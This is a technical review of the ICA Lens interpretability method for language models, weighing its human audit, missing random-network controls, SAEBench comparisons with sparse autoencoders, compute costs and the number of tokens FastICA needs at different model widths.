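Liu and Han describe the annotators only as experts. They don't say how many there were, how they were connected to the project, or how often two people would independently choose the same label. The second expert saw the first label before testing it, which makes agreement more likely. In the word intruder tests on embeddings, by contrast, the judges saw no labels.

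The audit also had no control group, whereas the embedding studies compared ICA components with other directions. Liu and Han did not have anyone label random directions from the same layers, so we don't know how many of those a patient expert with an interactive browser would have labeled confidently.

Their results table is a partial substitute, because a few of the sampled components are nearly Gaussian. Sorting all 150 components by kurtosis gives the following.

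| Excess kurtosis | Components | Labelled with high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 to 10 | 26 | 22 |
| 10 or more | 114 | 104 |

The annotators could label almost none of the components that resemble random directions, which suggests that they would have done badly on random directions too. But ten components is a small number, and the browser showed annotators each component's kurtosis, so an expert who expects low-kurtosis components to be meaningless may have given up on them sooner. A proper control would mix random directions in with the components and hide the statistics.

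### Would an untrained network look just as readable?

Even a perfect audit of that kind would not show whether the components are readable because of what the network learned or because text itself has a readable structure, which even an untrained network passes along.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis at the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. The equivalent test for a neural network is to run the whole analysis on a copy with random weights and see whether it still produces an explanation.

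In one of the paper's experiments, simple classifiers used BERT's activations to predict whether a film review was positive, and they did much better than guessing at every layer. But no layer was significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. When the classifiers predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random copies. The random copies did well because much of the information was already in the words, and random layers did not destroy it.

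The closest test to ICA Lens was done on SAEs by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a public family of language models, using models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and versions of the same models with random weights. For each of 100 features per SAE, a language model wrote an explanation, then used it to judge which highlighted tokens actually activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions. Scores dropped to near chance only in a separate control, which kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise at every occurrence, so a word no longer had a consistent vector.

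ICA should behave similarly. Suppose a network has random weights and gives each token a fixed random vector. Each common word is then an on/off feature with its own direction, and ICA should find many of these directions. An annotator could label them "after" or "any" with high confidence, and sentence tests would confirm the labels, even though the network had learned nothing. In Liu and Han's audit, 65 of the 150 components respond to particular words or surface forms, and an untrained network might also produce components of this kind.

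The longer-range components are harder to explain this way. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in trained networks became less token-specific in later layers. ICA finds more long-context components in later layers than in early ones, which matches the pattern in trained networks. A component that recognises gaming advice without relying on a particular word is also unlikely to come from random weights. The ERF is therefore a natural statistic for a dead salmon test of ICA. If components from a randomised GPT-2 all had an ERF near 1, the longer fields in the real model would be good evidence of learned structure.

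Training the method on real activations doesn't remove the problem either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while keeping some of their parts at or near random values. In one version the feature directions stayed random, and in another they could move only slightly from a random start. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. In a separate test on artificial data with known features, some much rarer than others, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features but still accounted for about 71% of the variance. Good scores on readability and reconstruction therefore don't show that an SAE has found most of the true features.

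All of these scores came from automatic tests, and a careful human audit might separate trained from random networks better. The missing controls would not cost much. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 randomised copies are enough for a test at the usual 5% level. But one of its recommended controls, applying a random rotation to the activations, would not work for ICA. Rescaling, whitening and FastICA all treat a rotated copy of the data exactly like the original, so ICA would find the same components with the same scores. Three other controls would each answer a different question:

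- Random directions in the trained model would show how readily annotators find a meaning.
- Directions through single activations would show whether a spike looks as readable as a feature.
- Components from a network with random weights would show how much of the readable structure comes from the text.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. Liu and Han call ICA a "first lens" and their labels "working hypotheses". The audit supports that use because an analyst who opens a random component will usually find a pattern worth testing. The controls matter for the stronger conclusion that the components are features the model learned.

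### Follow-up since June 2026

Liu and Han have done most of the visible follow-up, and no independent group appears to have repeated the audit or published a detailed criticism of it. By August 2026, Liu's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, listed fits for the larger Qwen 3.5 9B Base and a fit of the 2B model on chat data. Liu and Han also published a tutorial for one layer of Qwen3.6-27B. Their pipeline runs into memory limits at that scale because it loads all the activations at once.

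The later fits don't follow the published procedure exactly. According to *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, the new Gemma fit has all 2,304 components in each of the 26 layers after 50 iterations per layer, whereas the original procedure would have reduced the number of components in layers that failed to converge. *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2* lists about 5.5 million tokens instead of one million. A component's number identifies it only within its own fit, so the 150 audited labels don't carry over to these versions. Checking the labels requires the original fits, which Liu and Han released with the annotations.

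## Do ICA directions serve as well as sparse autoencoder features?

Two studies have compared ICA components with SAE features. The 2023 study found that SAE features were clearly easier to interpret in the early layers of a small language model. The 2026 study found that ICA components roughly matched public SAEs at detecting concepts and outperformed them when an edit could change only a few directions. But the studies used different tests, and the editing test is a poor measure of quality.

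### The 2023 comparison

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* compared SAE features with ICA components, principal components, random directions and the original coordinates. The model was Pythia-70M, which has six layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. The study took 150 directions of each kind per layer and scored each one automatically:

1. Find the 20 text fragments, each 64 tokens long, on which the direction scores highest.
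2. Show five of them to GPT-4 and ask it to describe what the direction responds to.
3. Ask GPT-3.5 to use the description to predict the direction's score at every token of five other high-scoring fragments and five random ones.
4. Take the correlation between the predicted and actual scores.

Perfect predictions would give a correlation of 1. The first five SAE features in layer 1 scored between −0.11 and 0.57, so the descriptions of SAE features were often poor too.

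On average, SAE features still scored far higher than the alternatives in early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. In the second-to-last layer they were comparable to ICA, the best of the alternatives, and in the last layer they were hardly better than the other methods.

An SAE feature is zero on most tokens, while an ICA component gives every token a score, which might make the component harder to predict. To test this, the researchers kept only the strongest ICA components on each activation, matching the SAE's average number of active features. The difference in sparsity explained at most a small fraction of the gap. Dictionary size didn't explain it either, because SAEs with half as many features as dimensions were about as interpretable as larger ones.

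The study also found that SAE features with higher kurtosis tended to get better interpretability scores. It gives the correlation as 0.24 in the text but 0.15 in a table, so kurtosis accounts for at most about 6% of the variation in scores. Skewness had a similar correlation (0.19 or 0.20), while variance had almost none (0.02). These results weakly support searching for features by either kurtosis or skewness.

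### Sparse probing

For the 2026 comparison, Liu and Han used two of the eight tests in *SAEBench*, a standard benchmark for SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) collected the tests because sparsity and reconstruction accuracy, the usual measures of SAE training, did not reliably predict how useful an SAE was.

Sparse probing tests whether a few directions are enough to detect a concept researchers chose in advance. For example, one dataset sorts news articles into topics such as world news. The test averages each direction's scores over the tokens in an article, then picks the k directions whose averages differ most between world news and other articles. It trains a linear classifier, called a probe, on those k averages and measures its accuracy on new articles.

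Liu and Han split each ICA component into its positive and negative sides, so the probe could use either one. They averaged the results over eight datasets and two layers of each model, and compared ICA with four alternatives:

- **Public SAEs**, such as Gemma Scope. ICA did about as well as these in all three models.
- **Matryoshka SAEs**, which learn their features in nested groups, so that a small group can serve as a dictionary by itself. Liu and Han tested these only in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where the versions with smaller dictionaries did worse than ICA.
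- **ITDA**, a sparse-coding method that needs little training. ICA did consistently better.
- **PCA.** ICA did consistently better here too.

The comparison with PCA is the most informative about kurtosis. A full set of components from either method contains nearly the same information, as in the study of word counts, so ICA's better results suggest that non-Gaussianity is a better guide to useful directions than variance is.

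How close ICA came to the SAEs is harder to judge. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each SAEBench test five times on one SAE, changing only the test's random seed. The SAE came from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, one of the layers Liu and Han used. The table gives the smallest difference between two single runs that would be statistically reliable.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
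|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 features | 0.345 | 0.039 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 |

With one feature per probe, a gap of less than about 3.5 percentage points could be noise. Chanin also trained SAEs on artificial activations with known features, and those with better sparse-probing scores had usually recovered the features more accurately (rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87). But with 16 features per probe, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 when the probe's target was a single feature, although some had recovered the features much better than others. A tie on an easy task can therefore hide a real difference. The version of sparse probing with 113 datasets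 was the most reliable test in the audit, and would be a better way to compare ICA with SAEs.

### Targeted probe perturbation

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether removing a few directions erases one concept without affecting related ones. It trains a probe for each class, such as world news, sport and business. It finds the N features most associated with one class, sets them to zero, and measures how much accuracy each probe loses. If the world-news probe lost 20 percentage points and the others lost 5, the score would be the difference, 0.15.

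In all three models, ICA scored higher than the public SAEs when N, the number of components removed, was small or moderate. Removing just a few ICA components damaged the intended probe and did little damage to the others. At larger N, the SAEs caught up and sometimes overtook ICA.

Liu and Han attribute this to dictionary size. The full set of 768 ICA components for a GPT-2 layer has 1,536 sides, so setting 500 of them to zero removes about a third of the available features, some of which are bound to matter for other classes. In an SAE with 16,384 features, 500 is only 3%.

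ICA's lead at small N could also come from its smaller dictionary. A large dictionary may divide world news between dozens of narrow features, so removing ten of them leaves most of the concept in place. With fewer directions, each one has to cover more of the concept. PCA also has a small dictionary, so testing it would show whether ICA's lead comes from non-Gaussianity or just from having fewer directions, but Liu and Han ran TPP only on ICA and the public SAEs. They also left out Matryoshka SAEs, which Karvonen and colleagues had found to be the best of seven SAE designs at separating concepts.

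A larger problem is the test itself, TPP, which Chanin advises against using at all. When 50 or more features were removed, every SAE in the audit scored lower as its training went on, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On artificial data with ten features removed, TPP scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.03) with how accurately an SAE had recovered the true directions. With 500 features removed, the correlation rose to 0.60, but it was even higher (0.71) for features that the SAE was too small to have learned, which suggests that TPP was measuring something else.

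ICA had higher TPP scores in three different models, so the difference is probably not noise. But it appears at the small values of N, where the scores are the weakest evidence of whether a method has found the right directions. Liu and Han acknowledge the audit and say that TPP shouldn't be judged in isolation.

TPP also measures the effect on probes, not on the language model's output, so it can't show that the model uses a direction, as the stricter definition of a feature requires. RAVEL, another SAEBench test, comes closer to showing this. For example, it edits features at the word "Paris" and checks whether the model now places the city in Japan but still says that people there speak French. RAVEL was also one of the least noisy tests in Chanin's audit. Running it on ICA components would be more informative than running TPP again.

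### Why the two studies disagree

A shortage of data doesn't explain ICA's poor results in 2023. The 2023 study fitted ICA to about 4 million residual-stream activations, four times as many as Liu and Han used, and the activations had fewer dimensions than those of any of their models. If the activations were pure noise, a direction through one of them would have an excess kurtosis of only about 0.07.

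Liu and Han blame the software used in the 2023 study, scikit-learn's standard FastICA program, which runs on a CPU and doesn't adjust for very long activations. The fits to GPT-2 Small showed that FastICA often fails to converge without Liu and Han's adjustments. When the scikit-learn program doesn't converge, it gives a warning but still returns its current directions, so some of the components scored in 2023 may have been unfinished. Their explanation is plausible but untested, because Liu and Han didn't refit Pythia-70M or apply the 2023 scoring to their own components.

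How each study treated signs may also have mattered. The 2023 paper describes a principal component as active only on one side of zero. If it treated ICA components the same way, it would have scored many on the wrong side, because FastICA assigns signs arbitrarily and most readable components in word embeddings have a meaning at only one end. Liu and Han allowed for this by giving the probes both sides.

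The tests also favor different kinds of direction. To do well in the 2023 test, a direction had to be predictable token by token, which suits a feature that responds to one word and is otherwise off. Sparse probing averages over a whole text, which suits a direction that responds to a topic across many words, as ICA components often do. Liu and Han compared the strongest ICA components and SAE features on a sentence about a trip to the bank. Most of the SAE features peaked at a single token or a short span, whereas some ICA components stayed active through "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash".

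Both results could therefore be correct. An SAE may be better for finding exactly which words trigger a feature, and ICA for getting a rough idea of what a passage is about. Testing this would require scoring the same ICA components and SAE features by both methods.

### Simple probes are a harder standard

Matching an SAE at sparse probing is a modest result, because SAEs are not the best tool for detecting a known concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on SAE features with probes trained directly on activations, using 113 datasets with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence implies another.

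To keep the comparison realistic, they imagined a researcher who tries several methods on each dataset and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to these methods improved the results. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding the probes would have slightly lowered average performance.

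SAEs gave no consistent benefit with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes, or with up to half of the labels randomly corrupted, even though their features already resemble concepts and so should help most when labelled data are poor. When the test data differed from the training data, such as when they were in another language, ordinary logistic regression on the activations often did better than SAEs.

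ICA has the same problem. If a layer has a full set of components, their signed scores are another set of coordinates for the rescaled activations, so a linear probe using all the scores can draw exactly the same boundaries as one trained on the rescaled activations. ICA can help only by concentrating a concept in a few coordinates. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs, which also concentrate concepts this way, didn't improve on simple probes.

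ICA and SAEs are therefore more useful for suggesting concepts that nobody thought to look for, which neither sparse probing nor TPP measures.

### How similar are the directions?

Liu and Han also compared each ICA component with the closest SAE feature in the same layer, using the absolute cosine between the directions that the two add to an activation. Most components had a moderate match. The table gives the lowest, median and highest cosines among the components they audited.

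| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

Some overlap would occur by chance because an SAE has so many directions. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 30,000 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.15 with any given direction. With 16,384 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, that cosine is about 0.09. The lowest matches in the table are therefore no better than chance, while the medians are several times higher than the chance level.

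Part of this overlap may arise simply because both methods tend to return directions along which the activations vary a lot. Liu and Han don't report a better baseline, which would be a random rotation of the whitened data, converted back to the original coordinates in the same way as the ICA components.

They also checked whether the matched pairs respond to the same text. At the token where each low-match component scored highest, the nearest SAE feature was inactive. For the three median components, the nearest SAE feature at that token was the most active one in GPT-2 and Qwen, and the 33rd most active in Gemma. The GPT-2 pair both respond to the word "after", although their directions are about 64° apart. Nine examples are suggestive at best, but they mean that a component and a feature can behave very similarly even when their cosine similarity is only moderate.

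A close match between an ICA component and an SAE feature can also reveal a bad label. The annotators labelled one Gemma component "female-centered narrative", but it has a cosine of 0.73 with an SAE feature that the public website Neuronpedia describes as positive affirmations and encouragement. The SAE feature scored 99.5 on a sentence about a woman who loves books, travel, beauty and cheese. The score fell to 77 when the woman was changed to a man, and to 40.75 when his interests were also changed to cars, football and video games. All three sentences are equally positive, so the Neuronpedia label is at least incomplete. The ICA label isn't quite right either, because changing the interests lowered the score more than changing the sex did.

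### SAE features change with the random seed

SAEs are an inconsistent standard for judging ICA, because two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with a feature in the other SAE was at least 0.7. In a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. In the much smaller Pythia-160M, SAEs with about 33,000 features shared 42%.

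Even after nine SAE training runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features were interpretable, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

Later work makes the disagreement look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. Most features appeared in nearly all the other runs or in hardly any. The unstable ones were active on fewer tokens and responded mostly to punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words. Removing them had little effect on the SAE's reconstruction or the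 model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

The unstable features pointed in different directions in each run, but together they spanned much the same subspace. As with the ring of weekdays, the data seem to determine the subspace but not the directions within it.

An ICA component without a close SAE match may therefore represent a feature that SAEs miss, or it may match one that another training run would have learned. Comparing the components with SAEs from several seeds would help distinguish these cases. In GPT-2, though, ICA and SAEs agree much less by the 0.7 standard than two SAEs usually do. The median ICA component's best match is only 0.44.

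ICA components can also change between runs, as Li and colleagues found in word embeddings. Liu and Han don't report how many of their components reappear when FastICA starts from a different random point. Until someone measures this, which would take one more fit per layer, it's hard to claim that ICA is more stable than SAEs.

### What each method costs

Liu and Han compare the resources used for their fits with those used to train the whole Gemma Scope collection, which exaggerates the difference. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs at three places in each layer of two models, and at a few layers of a third. The following table instead compares one ICA fit with one of their narrowest SAEs, both for a single layer of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream.

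| | ICA | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Storage at 32 bits per number | 9 GB | 37 TB |
| Directions | at most 2,304 | 16,384 |
| Arithmetic operations for the fit | about 5 × 10¹⁵ | about 2 × 10¹⁸ |

The last row is a rough estimate that assumes 230 FastICA iterations (the average per layer in GPT-2 Small) and one pass over the SAE's training data. The SAE needs 4,000 times as much data but only about 400 times as much arithmetic, because FastICA goes over its million activations hundreds of times.

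Wider SAEs take more compute to train. When training an SAE with 131,000 features, Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips. At that speed, training on the 8 billion activations they used for such an SAE would take about 24 hours. They trained their widest SAEs, with about a million features, on 16 billion activations.

But an SAE can be smaller than this. The SAEs in the 2023 study were trained on 5 to 50 million activations, each in less than an hour on a single A40 graphics card. By the same rough count, one pass over 50 million activations with a dictionary of 1,024 features takes about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, while fitting ICA to a million activations in the same 512 dimensions takes about 2 × 10¹⁴. ICA therefore saves little computation compared with a small SAE, although it needs fewer activations. Most of the saving in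 the table comes from comparing ICA with a much larger dictionary.

The compute that ICA saves also matters less when trained SAEs are already public. A researcher studying Gemma 2 can download the Gemma Scope SAEs, so fitting ICA instead saves little. The saving is greatest for a new model, or for a layer that no public SAEs cover.

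## How many tokens are enough for a model of a given width?

A million tokens is probably enough for FastICA to find directions with an excess kurtosis above about 6 in a model as wide as GPT-2 Small. Nearly all the components that Liu and Han sampled from that model exceed this. With the same number of tokens, FastICA would find only directions above about 28 at the width of Gemma 2 2B, and only those above about 160 at a width of 8,192. These are rough estimates, and nobody appears to have tested them on a language model.

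### The rates in tokens

The table converts the theoretical rates into token counts, leaving out constants. The best efficient methods known need about d² samples for features of moderate kurtosis, and FastICA from a random start needs between d³ and d⁴.

| | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 768 | 2,304 | 8,192 |
| d² | 590,000 | 5.3 million | 67 million |
| d³ | 450 million | 12 billion | 550 billion |
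| d⁴ | 3.5 × 10¹¹ | 2.8 × 10¹³ | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Tokens in the original fit | 1 million (1.7d²) | 1 million (0.19d²) | – |
| Tokens in the later fit | 5.5 million (9.3d²) | 1 million (0.19d²) | – |

*ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2* reports that the later GPT-2 fit used every token in Pile-10k, after cutting documents at 1,024 tokens. Gemma's tokenizer splits the same text into 5,255,414 tokens, and *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* used a million of them. The full set is only 0.99d², where d is the model's width, so fitting Gemma on more than d² tokens requires a larger text collection.

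The 0.19d² figure applies to a search over all 2,304 dimensions. When the original study refitted a layer with fewer components, whitening kept only that many dimensions, so the ratio of tokens to squared dimensions was higher. A million tokens is 0.75 times the square of 1,152 and 3 times the square of 576. The later Gemma fit keeps all its dimensions, so it probably has less data for its size than most of the original fits.

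### Why far fewer can be enough

At d = 768, three changes bring the requirement down from d⁴, or 350 billion tokens, to about 15,000:

1. **Many steps.** FastICA needs d⁴ samples to find a direction in a single step, but a normal run takes dozens of steps. The overlap only has to grow at each one, which takes about 15d³/κ² tokens. With κ = 1, that is 6.8 billion.
2. **High kurtosis.** The requirement falls with the square of the kurtosis. With κ = 50, it is 2.7 million.
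3. **Many sources.** A random start typically has an overlap of 1/√d with one particular source. If there are d sources, its overlap with the nearest is about √(2 ln d / d). The threshold depends on the fourth power of the overlap, so this divides the requirement by (2 ln d)², or 177.

Together they give

n > 15d³ / (κ²(2 ln d)²)

The peak along the feature must also be higher than the peak that noise produces along a single activation, which requires n > d²/κ, or about 12,000 tokens at d = 768 and κ = 50. The next table gives the larger of the two estimates in each case.

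| Excess kurtosis | d = 768 | d = 2,304 | d = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 380,000 | 7.7 million | 250 million |
| 50 | 15,000 | 310,000 | 10 million |
| 200 | 3,000 | 27,000 | 640,000 |

The number of tokens needed depends more on a component's kurtosis than on the model's width. At a width of 2,304 dimensions, a million tokens is three times as many as are needed to find a component with a kurtosis of 50, but only an eighth as many as are needed for one with a kurtosis of 10.

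Liu and Han's sampled components have a median excess kurtosis of about 24 in GPT-2 Small and 17 in Gemma, and the highest value in any model is 298. The median GPT-2 component needs an estimated 67,000 tokens, well below the million they used. The median Gemma component needs an estimated 400,000 tokens when the fit searches 1,152 dimensions, but 2.6 million when it searches all 2,304. So the original Gemma fits may have had enough data because they searched fewer dimensions, while the later fit may not have.

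These kurtosis values say little about weaker features that the search missed, and some would probably be lower on new text.

Even for ideal data, the estimates could easily be several times too high or too low. At 768 dimensions, the nearest of d sources has an overlap closer to 3.3/√d than to the 3.6/√d the formula assumes, which raises the estimate from 15,000 tokens to about 23,000. The calculation also assumes a fourth-power contrast and a fresh batch at each step, whereas Liu and Han used log-cosh and reused one batch.

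The formula also applies only to finding a single source. To find them all, parallel fitting starts with d directions at right angles to each other, so most sources have at least one start about as close as the formula assumes. But two sources can share the same nearest start, and that start can lead to only one of them.

The original GPT-2 fit used 1.7d² tokens, which is also close to the 2d² samples that were enough for FastICA in the ImageNet test by Ricci and colleagues.

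Estimating a direction accurately takes much less data than finding it. Auddy and Yuan point out that the error in a direction can shrink like √(d/n), while the error in the full set of fourth moments shrinks like √(d²/n). With a million tokens, √(d/n) is about 0.03 for GPT-2 Small and 0.05 for Gemma. So if a million tokens is too few, the search will probably miss components or return false ones, rather than return slightly inaccurate ones.

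### What would raise the estimates

Heavy-tailed noise can greatly increase the number of tokens kurtosis needs. The factor of 15 comes from the high moments of Gaussian noise. If one activation in a thousand is ten times as long as the others, the 15 becomes about a million, and the estimate of 15,000 tokens becomes about a billion. Log-cosh is much less sensitive to outliers because its slope never exceeds 1. The same outliers could multiply the variance of its random errors by at most 2.5.

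Liu and Han's rescaling to unit length avoids the problem too. In the later Gemma fit, each document also begins with a start-of-text marker, and the sample excludes that position, where massive activations often occur.

**Rare features.** A feature that is on for a share p of tokens appears about np times in a sample of n tokens. Two directions with the same excess kurtosis can contain features that appear at very different rates. An excess kurtosis of 50 can come from a feature that is on for 1.8% of tokens and supplies all the variance along its direction, or from one that is on for 0.01% of tokens and supplies 7% of the variance. In 15,000 tokens, the first feature appears about 270 times and the second only once or twice.

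If we knew which tokens contained the rare feature, averaging ten of their activations at d = 768 would give a direction with an overlap of about 0.95 with the true one. Ten appearances is therefore a reasonable minimum, although ICA doesn't have this information. This feature appears ten times in 100,000 tokens. A million tokens is enough for ten appearances of a feature that is on for one token in 100,000, but not of anything rarer.

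**Superposition.** If a layer holds m features of equal strength, and m is larger than d, dilution lowers a feature's kurtosis to κ(d/m)². Putting this into the noise limit d²/κ gives

n > m²/κ

The width cancels out, so the number of features sets the limit. The table shows this limit for two kinds of feature.

| Features in the layer | On for 1% of tokens | On for 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
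| 3,000 | 95,000 | 9,000 |
| 30,000 | 9.5 million | 900,000 |
| 100,000 | 105 million | 10 million |

If a layer held 30,000 features, a million tokens would be barely enough to find those active on one token in a thousand, and far too few to find the more common ones. A large number of features affects the search from a random start even more, because the number of tokens it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of features per dimension.

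The κ in this formula is the feature's kurtosis before dilution. The kurtosis measured from a fitted component already includes dilution, so it should be used in the original limit, d²/κ. Using it in m²/κ would count dilution twice.

### Tokens from one document are not independent

All these estimates treat each token as an independent draw, but Pile-10k has only 10,000 documents. A sample of a million tokens includes about 100 tokens per document, and the later GPT-2 fit uses about 547 per document.

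Survey statisticians use a simple correction for this. If any two tokens from the same document have a correlation ρ on the quantity being averaged, and the sample has b tokens per document, its effective size is

n / (1 + (b − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.05, a million tokens are equivalent to about 168,000 independent ones. The 5.5 million tokens of the later fit are equivalent to about 193,000, only 15% more, because they come from the same documents. Sampling one token from each of a million documents would give a much larger effective sample, although the model would have to process more text.

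The right value of ρ depends on the feature. It is probably close to zero for a component that responds to the word "after", which occurs in nearly every document. It could be close to 1 for a component that responds to a document's language or subject, and then the effective sample is 10,000 documents, however many tokens we record from them. That is 13 times the width of GPT-2 Small, but less than 2% of the square of that width. The effective sample is therefore smallest for the document-wide features that are hardest to explain as single-word detectors, such as Turkish text or immigration policy.

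Shared context can also produce false directions along which all the tokens in a document score highly. Suppose the activations are pure noise, except that tokens from the same document share a fraction ρ of their variance. Along the shared part of one document, each of its b tokens scores about √(ρd), which gives an excess kurtosis of about bρ²d²/n. With 100 tokens per document and ρ = 0.2, this is four times the excess kurtosis along a single activation. A million tokens would give about 2.4 in GPT-2 Small and about 21 in all 2,304 dimensions of Gemma, where 21 is more than the median of the sampled components. The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, but anyone with the activations could measure the real one.

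### The rule of thumb from brain recordings

*Automatic and Direct Identification of Blink Components from Scalp EEG* gives a common rule for how much data ICA needs in electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes. Under this rule, finding N stable components takes more than kN² time points, where k is about 30 for up to 32 channels. The study's 19-channel recordings would therefore need about 10,800 time points.

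For a language model of width d, 30d² tokens is 18 million for GPT-2 Small, 160 million for Gemma 2 2B, and 2 billion for a model of width 8,192. The original fits used about an eighteenth of that many tokens for GPT-2 and less than a hundredth for Gemma.

The EEG rule isn't directly comparable, for several reasons:

- It asks for every component to be stable, while a researcher exploring a language model can use a fit in which only some are.
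- Neighbouring time points in an EEG recording are very similar, so each adds less information than an independent sample would. Tokens from the same document have this problem too, but probably to a smaller degree.
- EEG researchers often use Infomax instead of FastICA.

The rule comes from experience with tens of channels, and the multiplier k may not stay at 30. According to *Neuroscience Information Toolbox*, k increases with the number of channels N, so the amount of data required grows faster than N². The amount of data FastICA needs from a random start also grows faster than the square of the dimension, though this may have a different cause.

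When a recording is too short, EEG researchers usually look for fewer components. *Neuroscience Information Toolbox* recommends reducing the dimension with PCA. *The Harvard Automated Processing Pipeline for Electroencephalography (HAPPE)* has users select a subset of channels, because a short recording is unlikely to give a reliable decomposition of all the channels in a dense net. Keeping 50 of 128 channels, as in its example, would reduce the number of time points needed from about 490,000 to 75,000 with k = 30.

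### Memory and computation

The next table lists the resources needed to fit one layer on d² tokens when each number is stored in 32 bits. An iteration of parallel FastICA takes about 4nd² arithmetic operations, half to compute the scores and half to update the directions.

| Width | Tokens | Storage | Operations per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 590,000 | 1.8 GB | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| 2,304 | 5.3 million | 49 GB | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
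| 8,192 | 67 million | 2.2 TB | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |

For a model of width d, using d² tokens makes storage grow as d³ and computation as d⁴. At a width of 8,192, a fit of 230 iterations, the average per layer in GPT-2 Small, would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about half a day on a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second. With the 20 to 50 iterations of the later fits, it would take one to two and a half hours.

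Reading the data may take longer than the arithmetic. If the 2.2 terabytes don't fit in memory, the program has to read them from disk at every iteration. At 5 gigabytes per second, reading them 230 times takes about 28 hours.

ICA Lens lists streaming and blockwise whitening, which would avoid loading all the activations at once, as future work. The covariance matrix and the FastICA update are both averages over tokens, so a program can compute them one block at a time. It would then need to keep only a few matrices of 8,192 × 8,192 numbers in memory, each about 270 megabytes.

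Recording the activations also takes computation. For a model with 70 billion parameters, processing 67 million tokens takes about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, more than twice as many as the 230-iteration fit. One pass gives the activations for every layer, but storing them for all 80 layers would take about 180 terabytes.

A fit with d² tokens at this width therefore takes a lot of storage and computation, but it is practical. The EEG rule would require 30 times as much of both. A fit with d³ tokens would need about 18 petabytes of storage for one layer, and d⁴ tokens is far more text than anyone has used to train a language model.

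### Reducing the dimension first

Keeping only the leading principal components looks like an easy way to need fewer tokens, but the benefit depends on where the feature lies. Suppose we keep a fraction f of the dimensions, and a share s of the feature's squared length in whitened coordinates lies in them. The best remaining direction has an overlap of √s with the feature, so its kurtosis falls from κ to κs². The noise limit becomes

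n > (fd)² / (κs²)

If the leading components contain the whole feature, s is 1 and the requirement is multiplied by f². If the feature is spread evenly over all the components, s equals f and the requirement stays at d²/κ. The search from a random start then needs more tokens, because d³ is multiplied by f³ and κ² by f⁴. Keeping a quarter of the dimensions would roughly quadruple the number it needs.

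PCA therefore helps find features with high variance but can make others harder to find, including many rare ones. In simulated data with two clusters, Grozavescu and Girolami found that PCA could recover an irrelevant direction first when it had more variance than the direction separating the clusters. In one case, giving PCA the correct number of signal dimensions worked worse than estimating that number from the data, because the extra dimensions contained only noise.

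Ricci and colleagues add that d⁴ is a poor rate even in small to moderate dimensions, so reducing the dimension with PCA doesn't solve the problem by itself. At 100 dimensions, d⁴ is still 100 million.

### How to check a fit

Estimates can suggest how many tokens to use, but only tests on the fitted components can show whether that number was enough. These tests check whether the components are stable properties of the activations, so a component can pass them all without being useful to the model.

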